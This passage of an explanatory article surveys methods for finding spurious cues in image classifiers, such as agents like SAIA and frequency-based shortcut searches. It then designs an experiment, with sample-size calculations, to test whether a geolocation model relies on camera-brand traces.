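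This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and yielded 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The researchers confirmed many of them with real photos. Photos of feeders without birds were classified as "hummingbird", and photos of graffiti without a train as "freight car". The researchers couldn't tell how many features the method missed, because nobody knows the full number.

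The method would probably miss a camera trace. The person may mark a component as spurious only if it shows an object that doesn't belong to the class, and a compression texture isn't an object. The method also requires a network trained to resist small adversarial changes. This training makes a network less likely to use faint patterns, so the inspected network might not have learned the trace even if ordinary networks had.

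### Agents that run their own experiments

Newer systems use an *agent*, a language model that can plan steps and run programs, to do the search. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one such agent, MAIA (2024), which answers questions about individual units in a network by collecting pictures that activate them, proposing explanations and testing these over several rounds.

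Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check on the agent's own conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, works as follows:

1. It generates or edits pictures to test what raises a model's score, for example by moving a teddy bear from a shop to a classroom.
2. It states a conclusion in words, such as "the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings".
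3. A separate language model writes prompts for pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right, and an image generator produces them.
4. If the scores don't separate as predicted, the agent revises its conclusion and starts again, for at most ten rounds.

The researchers built 130 test models with known cues, including colour, material, setting and the age or gender of a person in the picture. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of a MAIA-like agent that didn't check itself. In ten further models with two cues each, SAIA found both cues in four of the five that required both, but in only one of the five that responded to either. The other agent never found both. SAIA probably stopped looking after finding one sufficient cue, which is a serious weakness for photos that contain several traces of the same phone.

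SAIA also identified possible cues in models that people use. According to SAIA, YOLOv8, which locates objects in photos, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In real photos, its average score was 0.49 with the suggested cue and 0.07 without it. Other findings had weaker support from real photos. CLIP's score for "wine glass" differed by 0.06 between generated pictures with and without the suggested cue, but by only 0.01 between real ones.

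None of the 130 models relied on a camera trace, so SAIA's success rate at detecting that kind of cue is unknown. It would be at a disadvantage because it describes pictures in words and uses an image generator for its tests. Generated pictures have their own traces, and an edit may replace the camera's traces in the original photo. If SAIA added a crosswalk and the score changed, it could attribute the change to the crosswalk when the generator's traces were responsible.

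Alavi's program, PEEL, found cues that aren't confined to one part of the picture. He trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding four artificial cues to the photos: a patch in one corner, a border, a colour tint and a faint grating, the last two covering the whole picture. PEEL found all four in every run. However, the list of edits it could try already included all four, so this tested whether it could select cues, not whether it could discover them. Another version proposes its own cues from captions of the photos that a model gets wrong. Judged by keywords Alavi had fixed in advance, it named the right cue in four of five datasets under a lenient rule and two of five under a strict one. This version would probably miss cues such as noise reduction, which a captioning model is unlikely to mention.

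When eight cues all pointed to the same label, removing one and counting changed answers revealed nothing in three of five runs, because the other seven cues kept the answer the same. Measuring the change in score revealed all eight. Measuring the change in score would also be needed for a phone that leaves several traces in its photos.

### Searches that don't depend on location

Two kinds of search are better suited to finding camera traces. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) uses the first, which searches an image's frequencies for shortcuts rather than its regions. A program keeps only some of the frequencies, measures how well the model still recognises a class, and repeats the search in finer steps around the best combinations. If the model can recognise the class from a few frequencies, it may be using a shortcut that people can't see.

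Such a search needs no object, mask or caption, so it could flag a compression texture. But it finds frequencies without showing what produced them, and the same frequencies may carry both a phone's sharpening and the texture of real leaves. It may also miss a trace that is useful only together with other evidence. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that models relied on coarse patterns in six tasks where fine texture was the better guide, including detecting AI-generated images. Lower resolution made this worse, which fits the expectation that a geolocation model given small images would rely on a phone's overall treatment of colour and contrast.

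The other option is to search the model's errors for groups with something in common. *CB-SLICE* (2026) recovers known groups of errors accurately, but it works only on models that base their predictions on a list of named concepts, so it could detect a camera-brand cue only if camera brand were on the list. Researchers usually score these methods by precision, the share of photos in a proposed group that belong together. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that the proportion of groups found is harder to define, because one method may split a group that another merges. A high precision score therefore doesn't mean a method has found every group.

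Some programs generate a slightly altered picture that changes the model's answer, so that an analyst can see what the answer depended on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the change should be realistic and involve a single concept, but mustn't be too subtle for people to interpret. A change to a camera trace would be too subtle.

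So far, researchers have found whole-image cues that they already suspected or had put on a list of possible cues. The frequency search is the most promising exception. Camera brand is already a suspected cue, so an analyst can go straight to an intervention.

### A design for the camera example

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that brand A is common in Northland and rare in Southland. A test of whether a geolocation model uses the brand could have four steps:

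1. Count the brands in the model's training photos, or in the most similar photos available, and record in advance that brand A should favour Northland.
2. Choose scenes with little evidence of location, such as lawns and plain rooms. Select them with a phone that plays no further part, so that chance extremes don't carry over into the test.
3. Photograph every scene from a tripod with four different brand A phones and four phones from other brands, twice with each. Remove the metadata, crop the photos to the same view and resize them identically.
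4. Compute the log odds of Northland against Southland for each photo and average them for each phone. Compare the gap between brands with the differences among phones of one brand and between repeated photos.

A convincing result needs at least four phones per brand. There are 70 ways to pick four phones out of eight, so if brand made no difference, the four brand A phones would take either the top four or the bottom four places by chance in 2 of 70 tests, or 2.9%. With three phones per brand, the chance of such a split is 10%, however many scenes the analyst photographs.

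A gap in the predicted direction would show that the whole chain works. Testing the link from trace to brand takes two more checks. First, a linear probe trained on other phones should recognise the brands of these eight phones from the model's embeddings. Second, the analyst can save each phone's raw sensor data and process all of it with the same software. If the gap disappears, the phones' own processing was responsible. If it remains, the lens or sensor probably contributed.

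For the link from brand to country, the analyst can remove the brand from the embedding *h*. If **d** is the direction the probe uses to separate brand A from the rest, scaled to length one, the edited embedding is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · **d**)**d**

The model then estimates the location from *h*′. The gap should shrink much more than it does after the removal of a random direction, which serves as the placebo. This isn't conclusive, because **d** may also carry information about sharpness or the age of the phone. A developer who can retrain the model has a stronger test, which is to select training photos so that brand A becomes common in Southland and rare in Northland. The possible explanations then predict different results:

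| Explanation | Change of brand | Change of phone within a brand | After retraining with the shares reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses brand as evidence of country | Estimate moves towards Northland for brand A | Little change | Estimate moves towards Southland for brand A |
| The model responds to noise or sharpness, whatever the brand | Depends on the phones | May be just as large | Much the same as before |
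| The model ignores the camera | No more than between repeated photos | No more than between repeated photos | No effect |

Even the first pattern wouldn't prove that the network works out the brand as a separate step.

### How many photos a small effect needs

Some models return only the name of a country, so the analyst has to count answers. Suppose that a model places 64% of one group of photos in Northland and 50% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two such shares, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs about

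*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

photos, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The result is 192, or 195 with a common variant that pools the two groups for the significance test. If a road sign settles most cases and the shares are 99.4% and 99.0%, the same formula gives about 7,800. The difference is 35 times smaller, and its square is in the denominator. The required number rises only 40-fold because answers that are nearly all the same vary much less.

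Paired photos need far fewer. In two separate groups, much of the variation comes from the scenes, since one group may happen to include more photos that look like Northland. In a pair, both photos show the same scene, so only pairs with two different answers matter. If the camera had no effect, such changes would be equally likely in either direction, and six changes would all go the same way only 3.1% of the time. The analyst therefore needs enough pairs to be fairly sure of six changes:

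| Shares placed in Northland | Photos per group, different scenes | Pairs, same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 64% and 50% | 195 | 55 |
| 99.4% and 99.0% | 7,800 | 2,000 |

The last column assumes that every change is towards Northland. If 17% of pairs change towards Northland and 3% away from it, the difference is still 14 points, but the test needs about 80 pairs. Pairing also helps less with a vision-language model that picks its words partly at random, because its answer can change even when the photo doesn't. The analyst can reduce this by asking several times and using the most common answer.

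The test needs far fewer pairs if the model returns scores, because detecting "brand A" should raise the log odds of every photo by the same 0.56. If accidental differences between the photos in a pair have a standard deviation of 1.0, the test needs about (2.8 / 0.56)² = 25 pairs. This calculation accounts for variation between scenes but not between phones, so 25 pairs from two phones would reveal a difference between those two phones but provide little evidence about their brands.
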